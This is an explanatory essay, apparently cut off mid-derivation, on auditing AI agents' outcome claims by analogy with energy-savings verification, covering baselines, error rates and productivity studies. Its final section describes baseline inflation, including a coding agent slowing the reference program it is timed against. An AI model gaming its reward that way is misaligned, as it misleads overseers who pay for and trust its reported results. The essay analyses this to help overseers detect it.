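# How to Audit AI Agents' Claimed Outcomes When the Baseline Can Be Gamed

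## How energy savings are verified and what AI outcome claims share with them

An outcome claim is a statement that an agent caused an improvement of a given size compared with what would otherwise have happened. Examples are "it made the team four times faster" and "it cut the building's electricity use by a tenth". The agent may be a person, a company or an AI agent, which is a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to accept such a claim, pay for it or reward it. Judging AI agents' claims is new, but overseers in the energy business have judged outcome claims since the late 1970s, because contractors called energy-service companies install energy-saving equipment and recover their costs from the savings.

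Two published figures show how similar AI outcome claims and energy savings claims are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated that on 8% of the days these people contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours to write without AI. *Could what that ESCO sales rep said really be true?* (Coleman, Earni and Williams, 2014) added up the energy savings that contractors had reported for 49 US federal projects. The total was equal to about 434 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), 2% more than the contractors had estimated in their proposals.

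Each figure is calculated by subtraction. If an engineer spends eight hours on code that would have taken 30 hours by hand, the saving is 22 hours. If a building would have used 370,000 kWh in a year and its meter recorded 320,000, the saving is 50,000 kWh. A clock or a meter can measure the smaller number, but nothing can measure the larger one, because the engineer did not write the code by hand and the building did not spend the year with its old equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no counterfactual comparison and relies on AI models' guesses at how long the work would have taken without AI. *M&V Guidelines* (Rockwell, Walker and colleagues, 2024), the US government's manual for performance contracts, likewise says that an energy saving is an absence of use, so engineers have to infer it.

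The baseline is the estimate of what would have happened without the agent's work, and the overseer measures the result against it. Energy engineers also use "baseline" for the record of past consumption, and then call the estimate the "adjusted baseline", so the two are easy to confuse. Last year's bill, for example, is a record from which engineers calculate what this year's bill would otherwise have been. Most problems with outcome claims arise in that calculation.

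Outcome-based oversight means judging an agent by its results, while process-based oversight means judging it by the steps it took. With a coding agent, the first might mean paying for hours saved and the second reading the log of commands it ran and the changes it made to each file. Energy customers use some of both. Before anyone counts savings, inspectors check that the new equipment is in place and works as designed. They can find a missing boiler this way, but they cannot tell how much gas a new boiler saves, which also depends on the weather and on how many people use the building. Outcome-based oversight appeals most where the overseer cannot follow the work. A school board that knows nothing about chillers can still read a savings figure, but it then depends entirely on a baseline that it may be equally unable to check.

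### From shared savings to a guarantee

A performance contract makes payment depend on verified or guaranteed savings. In the earliest version, shared savings, the customer and the contractor divided each year's savings by a formula they had agreed on beforehand. According to Coleman and colleagues, the business boomed while oil embargoes and cost overruns at nuclear plants were pushing energy prices up, but then prices levelled off or fell. One major firm declared bankruptcy amid a scandal over projects that had earned the firm lucrative federal tax credits but saved little energy. Other customers and contractors too often ended each contract year in what Coleman and colleagues call "messy squabbling" over how much the customer had saved and therefore owed.

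The quarrels arose because, under shared savings, each kilowatt-hour added to the baseline raised both the contractor's income and the customer's bill by a fixed fraction of its value, and neither side could use a meter reading to settle the dispute.

Most of the market soon moved to guaranteed savings contracts, in which the contractor promised a certain level of savings and made up any shortfall. These contracts came with stricter and more open measurement and verification (M&V), the industry's procedure for estimating savings and checking that the contractor delivered them. They still used a baseline, but the contractor's incentive to inflate it changed. A contractor well above its guarantee gains little from reporting larger savings, while one slightly below it can avoid covering the entire shortfall by raising the baseline slightly.

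US federal law went through the same two stages. In April 1986 Congress gave agencies the authority to use these contracts, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, and the contractor was paid "a share of any energy savings" that resulted directly from the work. Agencies were slow to use it. In October 1992 Congress added a required guarantee and a ceiling: in any year, an agency's combined payments to its utilities and its contractor may not exceed what it "would have paid for utilities without an energy savings performance contract". That amount is a counterfactual, and Congress evidently saw the difficulty, since it called the amount an estimate and told the Energy Department to write the procedures for making it. Contracts may run for up to 25 years, so payments in year 20 can depend on the building's condition before the work, which nobody has been able to observe since year one.

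The industry badly needed procedures for verifying savings. Rockwell and colleagues write that in its early days, contractors mostly compared utility bills from before and after the work. This worked well enough for a while. But a bill also changes when the owner builds an extension, hires staff, uses the building for something else or adds machines, and more of these changes accumulated the longer a contract ran.

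The US Department of Energy began working with industry on a common method in early 1994, according to the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO), the non-profit that now maintains it. A North American protocol appeared in 1996, and interest from other continents led to a broader edition the next year, the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Performance Measurement & Verification Protocol* (1997), or IPMVP. It has been the industry's standard reference since, with revisions that EVO traces as far as 2022. The protocol lets customer and contractor agree on a method before either knows whom it will favour, though it cannot make the baseline observable. The market grew alongside the protocol. Coleman and colleagues put the known national volume of these contracts at a few hundred million dollars in 1990 and $5.3 billion in 2011.

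### The savings equation

The method compares two stretches of time. The baseline period comes before the work and supplies the data for the baseline; the reporting period comes after it and is the time for which the contractor claims results. In EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, cited here from a working draft for public comment, the general equation is:

savings = baseline-period use − reporting-period use ± routine adjustments ± non-routine adjustments

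A routine adjustment corrects the baseline for something both sides expect to vary, usually the weather, using a formula they agree on in advance. An engineer fits a line relating energy use to temperature from the baseline period's bills, then applies it to the reporting period's temperatures. A factory can use production volume in place of temperature, and a canteen can use the number of meals served.

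A non-routine adjustment is a one-off correction for an unexpected change, such as a new wing, an extra shift or a server room. The parties can list in advance the conditions they assume will stay constant and agree how large a change should trigger a correction, but an engineer has to work out each correction when the change happens.

EVO also restricts the choice of baseline period. The period should cover a full operating cycle, from the highest energy use to the lowest, and fall immediately before the owner commits to the project. It should include only time for which the parties know the conditions that governed energy use. These rules make it harder to choose a year that inflates the savings. Under the draft, estimates that require judgment should also lean toward not overstating the savings.

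A worked example shows how much the adjustments matter. An office building gets a new cooling system. Before the work, it used 20,000 kWh a month plus 100 kWh for every cooling degree day. Cooling degree days measure hot weather by adding up how many degrees each day's average temperature is above a fixed reference point. The baseline year had 1,000 degree days, so the building used 12 × 20,000 + 1,000 × 100 = 340,000 kWh. The reporting year was hotter, with 1,300 degree days, and the meter recorded 320,000 kWh. How much did the project save?

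- With no adjustment: 340,000 − 320,000 = 20,000 kWh.
- With the weather adjustment: the old building would have used 12 × 20,000 + 1,300 × 100 = 370,000 kWh in the hotter year, and 370,000 − 320,000 = 50,000 kWh.
- With the weather adjustment and a credit for a new server room that draws 30,000 kWh a year: 400,000 − 320,000 = 80,000 kWh.

The same meter reading, even if perfectly accurate, can support three different savings claims because each uses a different baseline. The largest claim is four times the smallest in energy saved. As percentages of their own baselines, the savings are about 6%, 14% and 20%, which a reader might mistake for the results of three different contractors.

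The first figure should be discarded because it doesn't adjust for the hot summer, which would have raised the old cooling system's consumption too. Choosing between the other two requires information that isn't in the bills. If the server room opened at the start of the reporting year and really drew 30,000 kWh, that consumption is unrelated to the project, and refusing the credit would be unfair to the contractor. If it opened in October, or replaced servers that were already running elsewhere in the building, the credit is too large. EVO treats tracking such changes as the main difficulty in verifying savings from a whole building's meter, and the later disputes over changed baselines also begin there.

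The contractor has a financial incentive to claim the server-room credit. If it guaranteed savings of 60,000 kWh at an agreed price of ten cents per kWh, the credit would cover its entire 10,000 kWh shortfall, for which it would otherwise owe the customer $1,000.

A further choice is which year the savings describe. The 50,000 kWh is what the project saved in the year that actually occurred, which EVO calls avoided energy consumption. A contract can instead use what the project would save in a typical year, which engineers call normalised savings. Leaving out the server room, suppose the reporting year's bills fit a new line of 18,000 kWh a month plus 80 kWh per degree day, which reproduces the metered 320,000. If the contract defines a typical year as 1,000 degree days, the old building would use 340,000 kWh in it and the new one 296,000, a saving of 44,000. Both savings figures are valid,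 but a contractor free to choose between them after seeing the weather would have an advantage, so the choice belongs in the plan.

### Where to draw the line: the four options

Every savings figure also depends on its measurement boundary, which defines the equipment, task or costs included in the measurement. EVO's protocol offers four options for setting this boundary and estimating what the meters do not record.

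| Option | Boundary | What the contractor measures | What it estimates | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: key parameters | The affected equipment | The quantity that matters most, such as watts per lamp | The other quantities, such as hours of use | New lighting |
| B: all parameters | The affected equipment | Its energy use, or everything needed to compute it | Effects outside the boundary | A variable-speed drive on a pump motor |
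| C: whole facility | The building or a large part of it | Total use at the utility meter | What the building would have used, from a model of past bills | Many measures in one building |
| D: calibrated simulation | Usually the whole building | Enough real data to tune a computer model | Energy use in the missing period | A new building with no "before" |

Option A is the cheapest. If 1,000 lamps go from 60 watts to 25, the contractor can measure the 35-watt difference on a sample, multiply by an assumed 3,000 hours a year and report 105,000 kWh. Any percentage error in the assumed hours causes the same percentage error in the reported savings. The assumed hours are a stipulated value, a number both parties accept in place of a measurement. Rockwell and colleagues want such values to come from a documented source, not from handshake agreements or rules of thumb. Under Option B, the contractor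 would install a meter on the lighting circuit and leave it there.

Measuring within a narrow boundary misses effects elsewhere in the building. Efficient lamps give off less heat, so in winter the boiler has to supply more, and the lighting meter doesn't record the extra fuel. Engineers call these interactive effects and are supposed to estimate them, or at least explain why they are small. Option C includes them automatically because the utility meter covers the whole building, but that also means it includes the server room. If the worked example used Option B on the cooling system, the servers' own electricity would fall outside the boundary. This would remove most of the dispute over 30,000 kWh, but not all of it, because the cooling system would still have to remove the servers' heat.

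Option C's second weakness is that it can miss small savings, because a building's energy use varies from month to month for reasons nobody records. EVO's rule of thumb is that, with monthly bills, a saving typically has to exceed 10% of baseline use to be distinguishable from that variation. Rockwell and colleagues put the threshold at 10% to 15% and want at least one year of earlier data, preferably two. The example's weather-adjusted saving of 14% is only just large enough. They also suggest using the whole-building method for only the first two or three years, then switching to a narrower one before changes in the building obscure the result.

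Option D reverses the usual order because a new building has no earlier bills to use as a baseline. An engineer builds a computer model of the building, tunes it until it reproduces the real building's consumption, and then removes the energy-saving features from the model to estimate what the building would have used without them. The whole baseline is simulated, but it is somewhat credible because the same model has had to match real readings, normally for twelve consecutive months.

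Cost usually determines which option a project uses. Coleman and colleagues found that, of 30 federal projects with ordinary government funding, 70% used Option A, which permits assumed values for part of the calculation, while 20% used Option B, 7% Option C and 3% Option D. They report roughly the same mix for federal performance contracts.

### From plan to annual report

Federal projects report savings in three stages, according to Rockwell and colleagues. After a detailed survey of the site, the contractor writes an M&V plan as part of its final proposal. The plan records the baseline conditions, the option chosen for each measure, the assumptions and their sources, and the grounds for adjusting the baseline later. It also gives "estimated" savings, and contractors generally guarantee about 95% of that number. Once the equipment is running, a post-installation report describes what the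 contractor actually built and gives "expected" savings for the first year. An annual report gives "verified" savings only after a full year of operation. This figure determines whether the contractor has met its guarantee and whether the government should adjust its payments.

The baseline has to be recorded before the work starts, because nobody can measure the old boiler after it is scrapped. An error or an overly favorable assumption in the plan can carry through every annual report for the life of the contract.

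"Verified" therefore means only that the contractor followed the plan, calculated the savings and compared the result with the guarantee. Reported savings, which the contractor calculates under the agreed plan, match achieved savings, which are what the project actually saved, only if the plan's baseline and assumptions were right. Contractors prepare the reports, while agency staff witness inspections and measurements. Coleman and colleagues note that some critics liken this arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

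The 102% from the 49 federal projects is the savings that contractors reported divided by the savings they had estimated. If a project's baseline was too high from the start, it inflates both numbers and the ratio still comes out near 100%. The figure is decent evidence that the equipment performed about as the engineers had predicted, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the baselines were right.

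Customers notice a gap between reported savings and what they spend when the bill arrives. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Your ESPC Savings Guarantee*, a 2019 guide to energy savings performance contracts, lists ordinary reasons a bill may be higher than expected even when the project works: hot or cold weather, energy prices rising faster than the contract assumed, longer opening hours, changed thermostat settings, a warehouse converted to another use, or poor maintenance. If none of these explains the difference, the contractor should pay or investigate further. The same factors can also make a project look better than it is, and the guide warns that a low bill after a mild winter does not show that the equipment has exceeded its guaranteed savings.

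### AI claims in the same form

Claims about AI agents often arrive as ratios. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a typical one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a time savings factor as

factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

The baseline is the numerator of the ratio, which divides the time work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. Subtracting the second time from the first instead gives the hours saved, which is how energy savings are calculated. If an engineer spends two hours on work that would have taken eight, the ratio is 4 and the saving is six hours. If the work would have taken only four hours, the ratio is 2 and the saving is two hours. In this example, halving the baseline halves the ratio and reduces the hours saved by two-thirds.

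METR applied the formula to 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, recorded in January 2026 as they worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It measured time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message to the agent. This measurement is imperfect because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing adds nothing to the count. METR estimated time without AI by having a language model read a condensed transcript and judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful part of the output. The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across individuals. METR treats them as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

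An "hours it would have taken" claim reports only the baseline. Epoch AI's 8% is an example. Its analysts had no record of how long the engineers worked, so they asked three AI models to estimate from the finished code how long each change would take by hand, and used the median answer. For the median code change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The analysts could infer a saving only because nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), both the baseline and the saving are estimates. Claude, the company's model, estimated that the tasks in a sample of 100,000 conversations would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help made them about 80% faster, which would leave about 18 minutes.

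| Claim | What plays the part of the baseline | What the claim sets against it |
|---|---|---|
| A building saved 50,000 kWh | A model of the building's own past bills, adjusted for weather | The utility meter |
| METR: tasks went 1.5 to 13 times faster | One AI model's estimate of the hours by hand | Windows of time in which a person typed |
| Epoch AI: 8% of contributor-days held over 24 hours of work | The median of three AI models' estimates | The length of a day |
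| Anthropic: tasks went about 80% faster | Claude's estimate | Another estimate by Claude |

AI outcome claims depend on a measurement boundary in almost the same way that energy savings do. METR's factor covers only the tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, much as Option B covers only the new motor. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at a factor of 4 and then sits in meetings for four hours has a factor of 2.5 for the day, because they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight. Both numbers are correct, but a vendor that advertises the factor of 4 to a customer who pays for whole working days has chosen the boundary that favours the vendor.

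The comparison with energy savings is weaker in two places, and both count against the AI claims. An energy baseline predicts what the building would have used, while the AI judges estimate what it would take to reproduce the finished work by hand. But Epoch AI points out that without the agent, the engineers would have built less or built differently. Similarly, if a customer started lighting the car park all night because the new lamps were cheap to run, a contractor would overstate the saving by assuming the old lamps had also run all night, when they never had.

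The other weakness is the lack of a baseline period. The office building had a year of bills from before the work, while most programming tasks are done only once. The closest energy method is Option D, which uses a model to supply a missing baseline and requires the engineer to tune that model against metered data. METR checked its AI judge against 34 estimates by its own staff. On average, the judge's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and usually higher. The staff were also guessing how long the work would have taken, so the check compares one estimate of the baseline with another.

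Energy engineers can observe the "without" case when the equipment allows it. If a project consists of new control software, they can switch it off, record consumption, switch it back on and compare adjacent periods. The comparison needs no adjustment if conditions hold steady. An AI agent is just as easy to switch off, but the people who use it may object. METR (2026) found that a growing number of developers would not join its latest experiment because they did not want to work without AI.

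## How far an honest baseline can be wrong

The contractor in the worked example had a financial reason to want the server-room credit. But even if the contractor, the customer and the engineer all want the right number, the baseline is still a prediction, and it can be wrong by more than the entire saving. An overseer needs to know how large such honest errors usually are, because it is hard to detect a real saving, or a quiet increase in the baseline, that is smaller than the usual error.

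### Testing a model on a year it has not seen

A model can fit the baseline period's bills almost perfectly and still predict the next year badly. An equation with enough terms can closely fit any twelve monthly bills, including a February bill distorted by a broken thermostat.

Researchers therefore test a model on data it has not seen. They collect two years of meter readings from a building with no known efficiency project, fit the model to the first year and use it to predict the second. Then they subtract the actual second-year readings from the prediction. The correct saving for such a building is about zero, so any saving they calculate is error.

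Two measures describe the error:

CV(RMSE) = √(average of (predicted − actual)²) ÷ average actual use

mean bias = average of (predicted − actual) ÷ average actual use

CV(RMSE) (coefficient of variation of the root mean squared error) gives the typical size of a miss in a single month or hour. Mean bias shows whether the misses add up or cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 30,000 kWh for each of two months in which no energy was saved. If the meter records 27,000 and then 33,000, CV(RMSE) is 10% and the bias is zero, so a savings report covering both months would be right. If the meter records 27,000 both times, CV(RMSE) is barely higher, at 11%, but the bias is also 11% and the report would show 6,000 kWh of false savings.

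The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) sets limits for these measures in its Guideline 14. A simulation tuned to monthly bills should have a CV(RMSE) of at most 15% and a mean bias within 5% in either direction. For hourly readings the limits are 30% and 10%, since single hours vary more than whole months. For a model of a whole building's past use, the 2002 edition allows a CV(RMSE) of up to 25% if the customer will have at least a year of readings after the work. But as Granderson, Touzani and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accuracy of automated measurement and verification (M&V) techniques for energy savings*, the guideline's requirements concern the fit to the baseline period. A model can therefore meet them without having predicted any readings outside that period.

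A model that errs by 15% can't confirm a 5% saving if the error applies to the yearly total. On the office building's baseline of 370,000 kWh, the saving is 18,500 kWh and the error is 55,500 kWh in either direction, so the result is compatible with anything from a saving of 74,000 kWh to an increase of 37,000 kWh.

If the 15% is a monthly CV(RMSE), the percentage error in the annual total is smaller, because high and low months partly cancel. With independent monthly errors, the typical error in a twelve-month total is 15% ÷ √12, or about 4.3%, which is still almost as large as the saving. If the errors follow a bell curve, a project that saved nothing would appear to save 5% or more about one year in eight. Urbatsch and Boyer's *Dude, Where's my Savings* cites Guideline 14 for the rule that savings should be more than double the model's uncertainty, or about 8.7% here. EVO's 10% rule of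 thumb is close to that. In practice the threshold is often higher, because monthly errors are not independent. A tenant who moves in during March and pushes consumption above the prediction will do the same in April.

### Errors in several hundred real buildings

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, ran this hidden-year test on electricity data from 389 commercial buildings in one utility's territory. *Performance Metrics and Objective Testing Methods for Energy Baseline Modeling Software* (Granderson, Jump and colleagues, 2014) describes the test, which gave each of five published models a year of readings to learn from and a year to predict.

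For half of the buildings, the predicted yearly total was within 5% of the metered one. The average error was higher, about 8.4%, because predictions for a tenth of the buildings were off by about 19% or more, and a few were off by more than 75%. All five models had nearly the same error in the yearly total, which suggests that much of it came from changes in the buildings that no equation based on weather and the calendar could capture. Shortening the learning period to six months hardly worsened the typical result, except with the model that used monthly data. Shortening it to three months increased the errors significantly.

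A small percentage error in the baseline can be a large share of the saving, because the saving is only a fraction of the baseline. In the office building, 5% of the baseline is 18,500 kWh, so with an error of that size, a reported saving of 50,000 kWh could really be 31,500 or 68,500 kWh. An error of 19% would be about 70,000 kWh, which is more than the entire reported saving.

In 2016 Granderson and colleagues repeated the exercise with 537 buildings and ten models, including several from commercial vendors. They chose their measures, CV(RMSE) and mean bias, after consulting about twenty people from the industry. When trained on a year of data, every model had a median CV(RMSE) below 25%, though up to half of the buildings could have exceeded that figure for any given model. The buildings were also a convenience sample, with 514 of them in two of the seven climate zones represented. However,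 the models ran automatically, and an engineer could have improved the predictions by making non-routine adjustments for changes such as a new server room.

Errors shrink when an overseer judges many buildings together, as long as some predictions are too high and others too low. When Granderson and colleagues grouped the 2014 buildings by line of business, the error in the group's total was below 2% for eight of the twelve groups. In the largest exception, 53 buildings in property rental and leasing, the model predicted 41.1 million kWh and the meters recorded 37.5 million. A contractor who had done nothing in those buildings could have reported a saving of almost 9% in good faith.

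### Engineers' predictions against measured savings

An engineer who estimates savings in advance must predict both the baseline and the building's consumption with the project in place, and can be wrong about both. Three comparisons, one of them a randomized trial, show how far off such estimates have been.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, studied about 30,000 Michigan households that were eligible for free insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces under a federal programme for people on low incomes. They could not ethically refuse the work to eligible families, so they encouraged a randomly chosen group to apply, with visits, calls and help with the paperwork. They then compared that group's energy use with that of the other households and attributed the difference to the extra households that took part. For example, if encouragement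 raises participation by five percentage points and lowers the group's average use by 1%, the saving per participating household is 20%.

The engineering model had projected more than three times the savings that the trial measured. The researchers found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, which is evidence against the explanation that families used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer. The random choice of households makes this the strongest design of the three. But few families responded to the encouragement, so the estimate depends on a small part of a one-state sample, the families who applied only because they were encouraged.

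Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, used hourly electricity data from about 2,000 Californian schools, without random assignment. They trained a model on each school's readings from before its upgrade and used it to predict later consumption. If the models also overpredicted consumption at schools without upgrades, that part of the apparent saving was not due to the upgrades. Electricity use fell by about 3%, only 24% of the saving engineers had expected. Heating, cooling and lighting upgrades did better but still delivered less than half of the expected saving. The study could detect a 3% saving only because it covered so many schools. However, the schools chose when to upgrade, and any mistake in the utility's records of expected savings affects the 24%.

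In 2016 Urbatsch and Boyer examined 128 school projects in the Pacific Northwest that had received incentives from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal electricity supplier. Of these, 99 were done under performance contracts, which come with guarantees. Verified savings for the 99 were 85% of the estimates, but that share depended heavily on the verification method.

| Method of verification | Projects | Who usually did it | Verified savings as a share of the estimate |
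|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation only, no metering | 19 | The contractor | 98% |
| Option A: key parameters | 14 | The contractor | 100% |
| Option B: all parameters | 6 | The contractor | 117% |
| Option C: whole facility | 56 | BPA engineers | 56% |
| Option D: calibrated simulation | 4 | BPA engineers | 160% |

The table cannot establish that contractors marked their own work generously, though that is the obvious reading. The contractors nearly always used one set of methods and the BPA engineers another, so nobody can separate the effect of the checker from that of the method. Contractors typically metered equipment for two to four weeks and extrapolated to a year, which can mislead even an honest engineer, for example when an air conditioner is metered only in May. The Option D projects, all new buildings, also count against the idea that outside checkers always find less, though there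 were only four.

Whole-building figures can also be wrong, since the electricity used by a school's new computers reduces the project's measured saving unless an engineer adjusts for it. Of 61 projects that BPA engineers checked at the whole-building meter, including a few outside performance contracts, 11 showed no saving. Some of these results are probably due to BPA's models, which used only outdoor temperature to explain consumption.

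Urbatsch and Boyer found support for another innocent cause, which they call baseline slip. In public buildings, years can pass between the first survey and the installation. For example, a survey might find a school's fans running all night, and the contractor might plan to fit better controls. If the caretaker repairs the timer the following winter, the school has already saved that energy by the time the contractor arrives. The engineer's estimate was reasonable when it was written, but it no longer describes the building. EVO's advice to end the baseline period immediately before the owner commits to the project guards against some of this slip, but not against changes during a slow installation afterwards.

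The 56% is compatible with the 102% that Coleman and colleagues found for federal contracts, because the 102% relies on contractors' own reports and the 56% on the electricity meter. The few contractors' reports that Urbatsch and Boyer could obtain for their school projects also showed much higher savings than the whole-building analysis did.

### What developers expected, felt and measured

Software developers who judge how much an AI tool helped them also have to estimate a baseline. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested those judgements for METR in a randomized trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they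 could use AI for it. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed, at about two hours each.

Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed. The researchers had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. The economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine-learning specialists 38%. The payments gave these experts no reason to overstate AI's benefit, but their predictions were further off than the developers'.

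A developer who spends 100 minutes on a task with AI and believes that AI saved 20% of the time is assuming the task would have taken 125 minutes by hand. The trial's estimate is about 84 minutes. The assumed baseline is too high by almost half, so a loss of about 16 minutes looks like a saving of 25.

The trial needed an adjustment too. On the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But random assignment had by chance given that group somewhat harder tasks, as the developers' earlier forecasts showed, and correcting for difficulty reduced the figure to 19%. This was effectively a routine adjustment, with forecast hours in place of degree days.

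The study included only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer task times. The developers knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the coding agents of 2026. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how agents affect developers now. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect developers perceived and the effect measured is more relevant to outcome claims, and it is less clear that better models would close it.

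People now report larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times. For questions about the value of the work rather than the time each task would have taken, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference can be genuine, because someone may use an agent to build a dashboard in ten minutes that would once have taken two days, and that nobody would have thought worth two days. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. As far as METR knew, the 2025 trial was still the only study to have compared self-reports with a field experiment that measured the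 same quantity in the same people, so nobody can tell how much to subtract from the newer reports.

### When people decline to work without AI

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update its trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helps and thinks the true gain is probably larger.

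The problem was who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers stayed away because they didn't want to give up AI for half of their tasks, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased their number. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

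A fair coin flip does not correct for tasks the developer withholds. For example, a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes four hours by hand. An agent cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the other five, so the average time per task falls from 4 hours to 2.5, a reduction of 37.5%. Now the developer withholds four of the five tasks that the agent speeds up. The researchers receive the other six, whose average falls from 4 hours to 3.5, a reduction of 12.5%. Their result is correct for those six tasks but understates the reduction across all ten by a factor of three.

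Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. A holdout, which leaves randomly chosen cases without the agent, can fail in all these ways if people are free to avoid it.

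Researchers have since tried baselines that do not ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had the same job, making a model-training script run faster, and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold one back. But the pilot measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one on a single task, and does not estimate how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

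Another approach uses companies that have not yet adopted AI as the baseline for those that have. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from 718 companies that had adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully reach the companies' software output. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The method avoids the volunteers' reluctance, but companies choose when to adopt, much as the Californian schools chose when to upgrade, and early adopters may already have been following a different trend.

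A company's own past can also supply the baseline, and the resulting estimates can vary just as widely even if no one cheats. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

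### Where the estimates held up

The same developers who misjudged the effect of AI were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

Some simple energy estimates also held up. Among the school projects that BPA engineers checked at the whole-building meter, Urbatsch and Boyer found seven whose savings had been estimated as a percentage of past use, based on an earlier project or an engineer's judgement. Together they achieved 106% of the estimated savings, while eleven projects estimated with contractors' proprietary computer models achieved 42%. Seven projects are too few to recommend arithmetic over simulation, and they may have been the easy ones. But a percentage taken from a finished project plausibly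 already reflects the effect of faulty timers and forgetful caretakers, which a simulation leaves out.

Experience may explain both results. A developer who has completed hundreds of tasks in a project has learned how long such tasks take. But people rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have little chance to correct a wrong belief about the difference. Expert predictions and self-reports are therefore more useful for describing the work than for measuring the agent's effect on it. METR's trial used developers' forecasts to adjust for task difficulty and random assignment to estimate the effect of AI.

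## Baselines that the agent can influence

A wrong baseline can cost an overseer a lot of money without changing how the agent behaves. If a contractor earns a share of a school's energy savings and the baseline is 20% too high, the school overpays, but the contractor still earns most by saving as much energy as it can. If the contractor can influence the baseline, it can also earn money by increasing the school's energy use during the baseline period.

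### Why a fixed baseline leaves the agent's choice alone

Let Y(a) be the result of an action a, measured so that more is better, and let B be the baseline. The overseer pays for Y(a) − B. An agent choosing between two actions compares what each would earn:

[Y(a₁) − B] − [Y(a₂) − B] = Y(a₁) − Y(a₂)

If an agent's actions don't affect the baseline B, the agent will choose the same action whether it is rewarded with Y(a) − B or Y(a). This is true even if B is badly wrong or random, because subtracting B changes the average reward for every action by the same amount. For example, suppose an agent could save a customer 30 hours by rewriting a slow database query or 10 hours by tidying a build script. Rewriting the query earns the higher reward whether the baseline is 100 hours too high or 100 hours too low.

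If the baseline depends on the action, the agent's reward is Y(a) − B(a). Lowering B by one unit increases the reward as much as raising Y by one unit, so the agent does best by choosing whichever is easier. Making the "before" or "without" case look worse in this way is called baseline inflation. The name fits energy, where less use is better and the payment is based on the baseline minus the meter reading, so a worse "without" case means a higher baseline. A coding agent can do the same if it can slow down the reference program that its own version is timed against.

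In the condition on B, "what it does" also includes which jobs the agent takes. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (Zhou, Balandat and colleagues, 2017) models companies that choose which Californian households to pay for using less power at a given hour. Each household's baseline is its average use at that hour on the ten most recent business days. The company cannot alter these averages, but it can gain by picking households whose baselines happen to be too high. Zhou and colleagues call the result "virtual reductions", which nobody in the model wastes power to produce, and found that they shrank with a more accurate baseline.

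Machine learning relies on the same cancellation. In policy-gradient training, a model tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts the probability of each according to its reward. Engineers routinely subtract a baseline b, often an average reward, before making the adjustment. Ronald Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this leaves the expected adjustment unchanged. If π(a) is the probability of action a and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the baseline contributes

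b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0
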